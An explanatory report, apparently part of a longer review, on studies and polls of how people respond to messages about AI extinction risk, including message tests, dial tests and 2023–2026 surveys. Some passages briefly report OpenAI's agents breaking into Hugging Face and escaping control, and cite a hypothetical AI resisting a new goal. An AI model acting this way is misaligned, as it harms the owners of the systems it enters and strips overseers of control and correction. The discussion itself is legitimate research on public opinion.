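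### A book talk at Harvard

A more recent study tested a longer message on a live audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. The audience asked questions afterwards.

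*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that 89 of about 180 audience members answered both before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies faced little outside interference. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

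The increase in the median exaggerates the typical change. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could move by 20 points when a few people moved to the next range. The average rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. This would be useful to campaigners if it holds elsewhere, since most of the public are closer to the newcomers. But Kestin and Soares asked people about their previous knowledge only after the event, so someone whose view had just changed might have been more inclined to say they had known little before.

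The audience was also unusual. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. Those surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, so some of the gap may be due to when they were taken, but people who choose to attend a talk on AI extinction risk are unlikely to be typical. After the event, 96% agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

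This study also had no control group, and the speaker helped write the report. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk, though the survey was anonymous. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument about extinction does not drive away an interested audience. It cannot show how much the argument itself changed people's minds, or whether a talk about a friendly AI would have changed them more.

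### Results by outcome

Only the Oxford experiment compared a warning with a remedy. In the others, researchers compared people's answers after a warning with their earlier answers, or with the answers of people who had received nothing.

| Outcome | Study | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Oxford experiment | No article | "Extremely high" rises from 2% to 9% after the fearful article; smaller effects after the mixed and hopeful ones |
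| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | Up by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
| Estimated chance of extinction | Otto | Earlier answers | Average up from 13.5% to 20.3% |
| Estimated chance of extinction or severe loss of power | Kestin and Soares | Earlier answers | Average up from 50.5% to 56.9% |
| Concern about present harms | Hoes and Gilardi | No headlines | No consistent fall |
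| Support for a regulatory agency | Oxford experiment | No article | Up after all three articles, which did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause | Oxford experiment | No article | Largest rise after the fearful article |
| Support for a six-month pause by laboratories | Existential Risk Observatory | Earlier answers | "Yes" up from 24% to 39% |
| Intention to read about AI risk or discuss it | Oxford experiment | No article | Small rises after the fearful and hopeful articles |

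The results on support suggest that the choice of message should depend on the policy. A group that wants an AI regulator has no clear reason to prefer either the warning or the remedy. For a group that wants a pause, the Oxford experiment favours the warning, while the Observatory's results suggest adding the case for a pause. None of these results shows which message would bring in more donations.

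The experiments also do not show that extinction is the most effective danger to warn about. It was the lowest-performing theme in the message test reported in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

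## Message tests by campaign groups

Academic experiments on AI messages usually compare two or three texts, but a campaign group may need to find the strongest of a dozen or more slogans because it can afford to advertise only one. Several groups that tested messages in 2025 and 2026 concluded that campaigners should start with harms people already feel and bring up extinction later or not at all. Their tests support a narrower conclusion, and most didn't compare these messages with a friendly AI proposal.

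### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

The test campaigners cite most readily comes from three organisations: the Seismic Foundation, which tries to involve the public in AI policy; the campaign agency Blue State; and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

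They used MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling). Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. This is easier than ranking all 18 messages, and it stops people from giving every message top marks.

The number of answers adds up quickly. With 1,063 people, 15 questions and four messages per question, there were 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is:

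score = share of showings in which people chose it as most compelling − share in which they chose it as least compelling

Suppose people choose a message as most compelling in 1,239 of its 3,540 showings (35%) and as least compelling in 531 (15%). Its score is 35 minus 15, or +20. A score of zero means that people choose the message as most and least compelling equally often, and Trippenbach and colleagues interpret a zero the same way. With this many showings, chance would normally move a score by only two or three points.

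Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People more often chose the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest.

The three messages about children had similar scores, so that theme seems to work however it is worded. Mental health did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average was zero. Extinction also had only three messages, so other wordings might have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested very few of the possible messages, but they found that the theme mattered more than the tactic, such as stating a risk directly or telling a story.

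Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid reminders of death, but messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably provide one and still got a middling score. They attribute the score to worries about global security at the time. Another possible reason is that people can picture how a weapon kills. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. A concrete danger can apparently hold people's attention even if it doesn't exist yet.

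### Differences by age and vote

In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among the youngest adults, although they write in their abstract that it did worst "across all demographics".

| Group | What stood out |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 | Existential risk ranked fourth of the six themes |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Responded most strongly to inequality |
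| Aged 35 to 44 | Paid more attention to mental health |
| Aged 65 and over | Had the strongest response to children and jobs |
| Women | Responded more than men to messages about children |
| People without children | Still ranked children second |
| Trump voters | Were among the most receptive to weapons of mass destruction |

About one in eight American adults is between 18 and 24, so the test probably included only about 130 of them. Their ranking is a reason to test extinction messages on more young people, but it is too uncertain to base a campaign on.

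### What a low rank means

MaxDiff scores compare the messages with each other but don't measure how persuasive any of them is on its own. Respondents pick one "most" and one "least" in every question, so the scores of all 18 messages average zero, and one message has to come last even if all 18 are persuasive.

A message about jobs might persuade 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, and a message about extinction might persuade 10. If everyone found the extinction message slightly weaker than the rest, they would choose it as least compelling every time they saw it. It would then score −100, the worst possible result, even though it would win nearly as many signatures as the jobs message.

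Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their test shows only that Americans found the three messages about existential risk less compelling than those about jobs and children. The Existential Risk Observatory and others found that people became more worried, and sometimes more willing to support a pause, after reading about extinction. In a pilot study that Wilson described on the Effective Altruism Forum, people read an explanation of superintelligence for three minutes. Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that people are indifferent to the subject.

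An average score can also hide a minority who feel strongly. If 20% of people choose a message as most compelling and 45% as least, it scores −25. A candidate who needs half the votes should drop it, but a charity might keep it because a few hundred committed donors can fund the charity even if everyone else ignores its appeal.

The top score for jobs is also open to doubt. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the risk to them as a political matter. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. They might well find a message about jobs compelling but respond by retraining rather than acting politically.

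### A British test of willingness to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to measure mobilisation more directly in a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults. Participants read about AI harms and then answered questions about their willingness to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder new to AI safety, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

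The top topic scored exactly 100, so the index probably measures every topic against the best one. If so, extinction's score of 14 suggests that it was far behind, not that only 14% of people would act. This is stronger evidence than a ranking of slogans because the participants had spent time reading about the subject.

By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3% in Battiston and colleagues' experiment. The higher figure combines all participants, so it does not show whether people who read about extinction were less likely to sign.

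Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may explain why environmental harms did so well, since people can be angry with a company that wants to build a data centre near their homes. A machine that does not exist yet is harder to be angry about, although campaigners could direct anger at the companies trying to build it. Fear raised risk perception most in the Oxford experiment, so the emotion that convinces people of a danger may not be the one that leads them to act.

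Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one. The two countries may differ, but the American test also had no environmental theme to compare with jobs. News also affects responses. Anger about child safety rose sharply in participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over fake nude images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, peaked. Both tests took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so extinction might score higher now.

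The LessWrong essay supports these results with a real-life example. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes a minute and attending a march takes most of a day. The townspeople also had a specific decision to influence, whereas no single authority could grant what PauseAI asked for.

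### Dial tests with conservatives and liberals

In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down to record how they feel about what they are hearing. Researchers can see which sentences make the ratings fall and then ask why. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports two rounds of tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

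The script in favour of safety rules began with present harms such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks and finished with six policies. In the first round, the argument for taking catastrophe seriously was that Musk, Altman and Amodei had themselves warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. They may have doubted the executives' motives, as do critics who call warnings of doom a form of marketing. AI Impacts' informal survey also found that citing experts' worries was a poor argument.

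For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, because something similar had already happened.

Engagious credits the real example with making the second audience easier to convince, and that is probably right. But the new script had other changes that could also explain the difference. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have preempted that objection. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better.

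These were also small, qualitative tests. Focus groups usually have about ten members, who hear each other's opinions, and Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. Its findings can help identify arguments that fail to persuade or phrases that annoy people, but they cannot show what share of American conservatives would reject a warning from Altman.

One of the more useful findings for campaigners concerns the policies:

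- tests of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more local control over data centres

In the first round, participants supported the six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A group that wants this kind of law may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause human extinction. But none of the proposals would halt AI development, and people might want a much stronger reason to support that.

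Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some of the men worried that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the measures, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them. In terms of the extended parallel process model, these doubters saw the danger but questioned whether the response would work.

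A British test also suggests that a message should include something to do. *UK Compass* reports a dial test of five policy messages, in which the strongest ones named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what should happen next. Those messages were closer to a remedy message than to a bare warning. But they also gave people someone to blame, so the test does not show how much the remedy contributed.

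### Doubts about large promises

Engagious also tested a pro-AI script with claims that AI would rapidly improve health, longevity, food production and the economy. Participants disbelieved many of these claims. They did not expect AI to solve the problem of its own energy use, and they did not see it as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of voters by the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life. Voters were split on a passage by Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, which says that AI may be the best thing civilisation has ever created and that developing it is a moral obligation. 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. The two statements with the highest net agreement both attacked AI, and one of them said that AI was working to install a rich and powerful elite.

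*Persuasion with Precision* (2026) reports a randomised survey of 2,004 British adults by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies. Across age groups and political divides, respondents found the smaller promise of shorter waiting times and better care in the National Health Service more persuasive than dramatic visions of how AI might transform society.

This is a problem for friendly AI proposals, which often promise more than Andreessen does. A superintelligence that ends disease may sound even less likely than one that kills everyone. In Schubert, Caviola and Faber's study, participants judged extinction to be worse when they were asked to assume that the future would otherwise be very good. A charity's readers would have to believe in that future, and the dial tests suggest that many would not. A research group might do better to promise an AI that does what its users ask and can be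 switched off.

### Explaining AI instead of praising or fearing it

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that studies how to communicate about social problems, recommends avoiding both kinds of story. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) advises campaigners to explain how people build AI and how it picks up society's biases, and then to give concrete examples, such as software that sends more police to black neighbourhoods because officers made more arrests there in the past. The institute wants to replace stories about corporate interests and "inevitable harms" with the idea that people can design AI to serve the public.

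The advice draws partly on three surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read one of 32 messages for at least 30 seconds, while a control group in each survey read nothing. The effects were modest. Two messages described the people who choose the data, write the programs and interpret the results. These reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6% compared with the control group. A message that AI "echoes" society's biases hardly changed agreement that biased AI does harm. A version adding that AI also echoes the interests of powerful people increased agreement by 6.5%.

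With 32 messages and several sets of questions, a few results would look significant by chance. The FrameWorks Institute also asked about support for rules such as independent audits of AI companies' data, but the survey figures it published to support its recommendations all measure beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues found that a text could change people's beliefs about AI a great deal but their opinions on regulation much less, so a better understanding of bias may not persuade many people to support a new law.

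In the second survey, some people read a vision of a better future in which AI benefits everyone, others read that companies were putting profit above the public, and others read both. The FrameWorks Institute published no figures for these messages and did not recommend one over another. Presumably neither the hopeful vision nor the criticism stood out.

The FrameWorks Institute's most contentious advice is that campaigners should define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and add that AI is not aware or conscious. In interviews and focus groups, people who had said that AI might one day take over seemed reassured. The institute counts this as a success, because people could then concentrate on bias and on what they can control.

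Anyone who thinks that AI could cause human extinction would call the definition a failure, because their argument does not depend on consciousness. The Singularity Institute's car-painting AI would resist a new goal even if it were not conscious. The definition also makes AI sound easier to control than OpenAI's agents were in July 2026, long after the surveys ended. An audience that accepted the definition would have less reason to support either a pause or a project to make superintelligence friendly.

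### The strategy of leading with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues have a different reason for putting extinction aside. They take the danger seriously and want laws that reduce it, and they think campaigners can get those laws by talking about something else. Their strategy has three steps:

1. Campaigns about jobs, children and relationships make AI a more salient political issue.
2. Politicians under pressure from many different groups pass laws.
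3. Those laws require safety tests, independent audits, legal liability and openness, which also help to prevent catastrophes.

The message tests support the first step, and the 2026 elections suggest that politicians respond when voters are angry about data centres. The third step is the weakest. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, and that the industry could dismiss the campaign as a moral panic. They hope AI policy will develop as environmental policy did, with separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy growing into a lasting political cause.

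*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a more specific precedent. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, her father spoke out about the harmful material that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The debate moved from bad content to the design of the platforms, and Britain later passed the Online Safety Act, which ministers can extend to new offences. The essay's least proven claim, by its own account, is that laws of this kind overlap with the rules needed for the most powerful AI. It is also a much shorter step from harmful posts to the algorithm that recommends them than from chatbots that harm teenagers to a superintelligence that nobody can control.

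In Engagious' first round, the researchers expected a script that started with familiar harms to earn enough credibility to make its later warning of catastrophe believable. But the warning became plausible only when they added a real incident in which AI agents had escaped control. If this holds more widely, a campaign about jobs and children could persuade people on those issues and still leave them as doubtful about extinction as before.

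The strategy also suits some remedies better than others. Safety tests are a natural response to a chatbot that has harmed a child, and they may also catch more serious dangers. An international ban on superintelligence is not a natural response to that harm, so a group like MIRI would still have to explain at some point why it wants one.

### Sponsors, clicks and donations

Nearly all the organisations behind these tests had an interest in the result. The Seismic Foundation had published a report on AI's threat to "everything we care about" before it tested messages about everyday concerns. Teneo subtitled its study "Winning the AI Argument". Social Change Lab's recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, and messages about environmental harms performed best in its trial. These interests do not make the results false, and Social Change Lab registered its trial in advance, which limited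 its ability to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Warnings of extinction had moved Trippenbach and colleagues themselves, so they had some reason to hope that such warnings would work on others.

Advisers also reuse the same few results. Safe to Say tests messages on 17 simulated audiences instead of real people, and its *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* lists the Seismic test and the Social Change Lab trial among its evidence. The LessWrong essay also relies on both. When several sources recommend leading with present harms, they may all be repeating two studies.

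Most of the tests measured opinions or intentions, but advertising provides some evidence of behaviour. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which warns on its website that AI could end humanity, reports that, without any targeting, 5% of people who see its best advertisements click on them, and up to 11% do in some audiences. If those figures are accurate, talk of AI risk can attract attention. But they are self-reported, cover only the fund's best advertisements, and do not show what people did after they clicked.

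None of these groups reported asking participants for money, although testing donations need not be expensive. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for experiments with eight conditions, or roughly 200 per condition. Researchers could pay participants a small bonus, have them read either a warning or a friendly AI proposal, and then let them give some of the bonus to an AI safety charity.

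A test with 200 people in each group would probably be too small. If 10% of people donated after the warning and 15% after the proposal, it would miss the difference more than half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 700 people in each group, or 1,400 in total. That is slightly fewer than the 1,500 Social Change Lab planned to recruit if it raised only its minimum budget of $25,000.

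## What opinion surveys show

How people react to a message about AI depends partly on what they already believe. If most readers already think the danger is real, a charity that warns of extinction has less to prove, and one that offers a remedy has a larger audience. Opinion surveys can show roughly how many people hold that belief. In April 2023, only 22% of Americans thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. In September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity. Opinion has probably changed a lot, but these figures come from different questions, and the wording accounts for some of the gap.

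### American opinion in 2023

On 14 April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults online. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reported that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm than good. When people had to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI, the smallest share for any specific cause listed.

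Two-thirds of the Americans surveyed thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than humans. Many therefore accepted one premise of the extinction argument without accepting its conclusion. A warning focused on how intelligent AI will become would have added little to what they already believed.

Support for restricting AI was also much more common than belief that it would cause human extinction. In the same survey, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs. People who worried more about AI, or thought extinction more likely, were more inclined to support the pause, but the totals show that many people who did not expect AI to kill everyone supported it too.

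Elsey and Moss also considered whether people were hiding their fears to avoid sounding irrational. They asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents held that view themselves. Some may have attributed to others a belief they were embarrassed to admit, or they may simply have guessed too high.

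### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

After the CAIS statement on extinction appeared in May 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In that sample, 31% (about 340 people) disagreed. The researchers sorted their comments by theme, and one comment could fall under several.

| Reason for disagreeing with the statement | Share of those who disagreed |
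|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% |
| AI brings benefits | 9% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The idea is science fiction | 3% |

Campaigners often worry that an extinction warning will sound like a film plot. Only about ten people gave that as their reason, though others who wrote that AI would not cause extinction may also have had films in mind. The comments cannot be used to test terror management theory, because people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and nobody is likely to write that they would rather not think about death.

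The statement probably prompted the most common objection, that other problems mattered more, because it ranked AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone could reject that comparison and still want laws to make AI safer. Many comments mentioned climate change, which the statement left out. Among the younger half of those who disagreed, 43% said other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of the older half.

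A friendly AI proposal would not answer this objection any better than a warning does, because both ask people to put a distant danger ahead of problems they can already see. It might do better with those who think AI is not a threat yet, since a research plan can explain why the work has to start early. People who believe that humans will stay in control are harder to persuade, because a plan to make AI friendly sounds unnecessary to anyone who thinks machines do as they are told. This view is more common than the table suggests. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2025, 41.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that AI systems which generate text and images "can only do what humans tell them to do".

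### The polls of September 2026

Four large American polls took place or appeared within about two weeks in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the public warnings that followed.

Politico commissioned the first poll from Public First, a London polling company, not the American super PAC network of the same name. The company surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September, starting the day after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

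Given a choice between two views in the same poll, 48% of respondents said AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% said it should continue because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. This suggests that the argument about danger now has more support. But because the first option also described AI as "good enough", people who saw no need for better chatbots could have chosen it without being afraid.

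YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use AI to harm others. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI altogether. Most preferred to slow it down instead, because they thought the United States needed to develop AI to compete, and to do so faster than China.

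From 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on 30 September 2026, reported that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 11% were not concerned at all. It also found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed.

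The polls also show a political divide that earlier surveys had not found. In 2023, Elsey and Moss saw no clear difference between the parties in support for a pause. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans put the risk to society in the top two of five categories. But in September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 58% of Kamala Harris voters wanted a pause, compared with 44% of Trump voters. Trump had by then dismissed the warnings, which may have influenced his supporters. Harris and Trump voters differed less on the danger itself, with 70% and 60% seeing at least a moderate risk. Republicans who take the risk seriously may still dislike the government restraining an industry, as some conservatives did in Engagious' dial tests.

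### How wording changes the figures

The table shows the share of Americans who gave each answer when pollsters asked about AI and human extinction. The figures for YouGov's 2023 poll come from Elsey and Moss.

| Poll | What people judged | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | The possibility that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
| YouGov, 2023 | Human extinction caused by AI, at any time | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
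| Elsey and Moss, 2023 | The same, within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% |
| Elsey and Moss, 2023 | The same, within 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9% |
| Politico, 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least moderate | 63% |
| Politico, 2026 | The same | Significant or almost certain | 37% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | The possibility that future AI will threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

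"Likely" refers to probability, while "risk" also suggests how bad the outcome would be. So a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might reasonably call that a moderate or even significant risk, but would hardly call extinction likely. "Concerned" is vaguer still. Elsey and Moss pointed out that it could mean people think extinction is probable, think it would be terrible (as almost everyone does), or feel anxious about it.

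Setting a deadline also makes a large difference. The 44% in YouGov's poll could have been thinking of the distant future, and the share was half as large when Rethink Priorities limited the question to 50 years. Politico's question had no deadline either. Its summary, which Common Dreams quotes, was that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", which is fair if it means only that they do not rule it out. Landymore's headline about terrified Americans greatly overstates the answers, since 26 of the 63 percentage points came from people who chose "moderate".

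The safest comparison over time is between the two questions about concern. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were very or somewhat concerned rose from 46% to 73%, and the share who were very concerned rose from 18% to 38%. The 2026 question asked about AI "potentially" threatening human survival, which is milder than the 2023 wording about ending the human race. This change probably explains part of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain why the share who were very concerned doubled.

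Comparisons of benefits and harms are much less reliable, because the apparent trend depends on which earlier poll is the baseline. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 34% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives and 53% expected more harm. The share expecting more good was 48% in an April 2023 poll but only 9% in a Monmouth University poll that January, so optimism appears either to have fallen sharply or to have almost quadrupled. Public opinion did not swing by 39 points in the three months between the two earlier polls. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can "think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind. It also offered fewer answer options, so 46% chose an equal balance of good and harm.

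In the same two polls, support for a regulator like the Food and Drug Administration was 55% in one and 70% in the other, although the questions were worded almost identically. A difference of ten or fifteen points between two pollsters' results is therefore weak evidence that anyone has changed their mind.

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. Politico's poll asked people to choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options. In that poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's poll didn't offer a slowdown, so many people who would have preferred one probably chose the pause.

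It is also doubtful whether fear of extinction has won new supporters for a pause. Support was 48% in 2026, slightly lower than the 51% in 2023, and opposition was higher. The 2023 question was about a pause on certain kinds of research that some technology leaders had requested, while the 2026 question reminded people of the benefits they might lose, so support may have grown without these figures showing it. Still, the figures give no evidence that support for a pause has risen as quickly as concern.

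The 86% support for safety standards has a different weakness. The question mentioned slower development as a drawback, but 77% of the same respondents wanted AI companies to stop or slow down, so most of them did not see it as one. Support usually means more when people give it despite a drawback, so a question that mentioned higher taxes or fewer new medicines would have been a harder test.

### Concern and salience

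Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with others. People can say they are very concerned about AI when a pollster asks, yet rarely think about it otherwise. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race, while 72% told Rethink Priorities that in daily life they worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all.

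The Seismic Foundation found the same gap in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. But according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health, unemployment and other problems. Years of warnings might have contributed to the 60%, but they had not made AI a priority by then.

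A more recent ranking places AI much higher. Each year, Chapman University asks Americans how much they fear each item on a long list. In 2026, AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Both ranked above climate change. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% of respondents feared the first and 49.7% the second, and notes that the margin of error leaves the order of third to tenth place uncertain.

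Chapman's researchers first asked about AI in 2026, so nobody knows where it would have ranked before, although the headline suggests that it has climbed the list. The list also measures fear of each item separately, and someone who is afraid of 40 things may want politicians to deal with only two of them. The survey took place from 7 to 21 April, according to Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, so these fears arose before the events of the summer.

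Which dangers of AI seem to matter most also depends on whether a poll asks people to rate them or choose between them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could give both the top rating. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents.

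Concern about AI may fail to become a priority partly because people expect the harm to fall on others. Eom and colleagues surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025 and found that 49% rated the risk to society in the top two categories, but only 24% rated the risk to themselves that high. Opinion on jobs is similar. According to WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. The question to workers was about the near future, which accounts for some of the difference. But the fear-appeal experiments found that messages work better when they stress the reader's own risk, which many readers evidently don't feel yet.

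Some people worry about AI but feel they can do nothing about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who took part in the AP-NORC poll, worried about self-driving trucks and mentioned *The Terminator*. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. The extended parallel process model predicts that a remedy would help someone like him, but he is one respondent, and the polls did not measure how many others feel as he does.

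People who worry about AI may find it hard to vote on the issue if they see no difference between the parties. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Data centres give voters a more definite choice, because they can support or oppose limits on building them. Common Dreams reports another Associated Press poll, published on 16 September 2026, in which about 60% supported limits on new data centres, with little difference between the parties. About two-thirds of Democrats were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025.

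### Hopes that persist beside the fears

Surveys find hope about AI as well as fear. People who told CBS News that AI would create more problems than it solves also expected it to help with medical treatments and scientific breakthroughs. More workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than thought it would make them harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. In Chapman's survey, people were more hopeful than afraid about medical advances that lengthen life and new ways to produce clean energy, but those questions were about technology in general.

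In a survey by Eom and colleagues, 45% of respondents at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. 70% expected harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth expected both. Only 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI whatever its benefits, and the same share agreed that humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of it. This suggests that the enthusiasts' strongest language appeals to no more people than outright rejection does.

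Many people already believe that AI will help medicine, and they want it to slow down anyway. A benefit message is therefore less useful to a safety organisation than it might seem, because it would tell them nothing new. A remedy message can make better use of their belief by presenting safety as the way to get the medicines without the catastrophe. That fits what most respondents told CBS News they wanted, but it does not mean that they would trust a particular group to build a superintelligence for them.

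### Trust in companies and scientists

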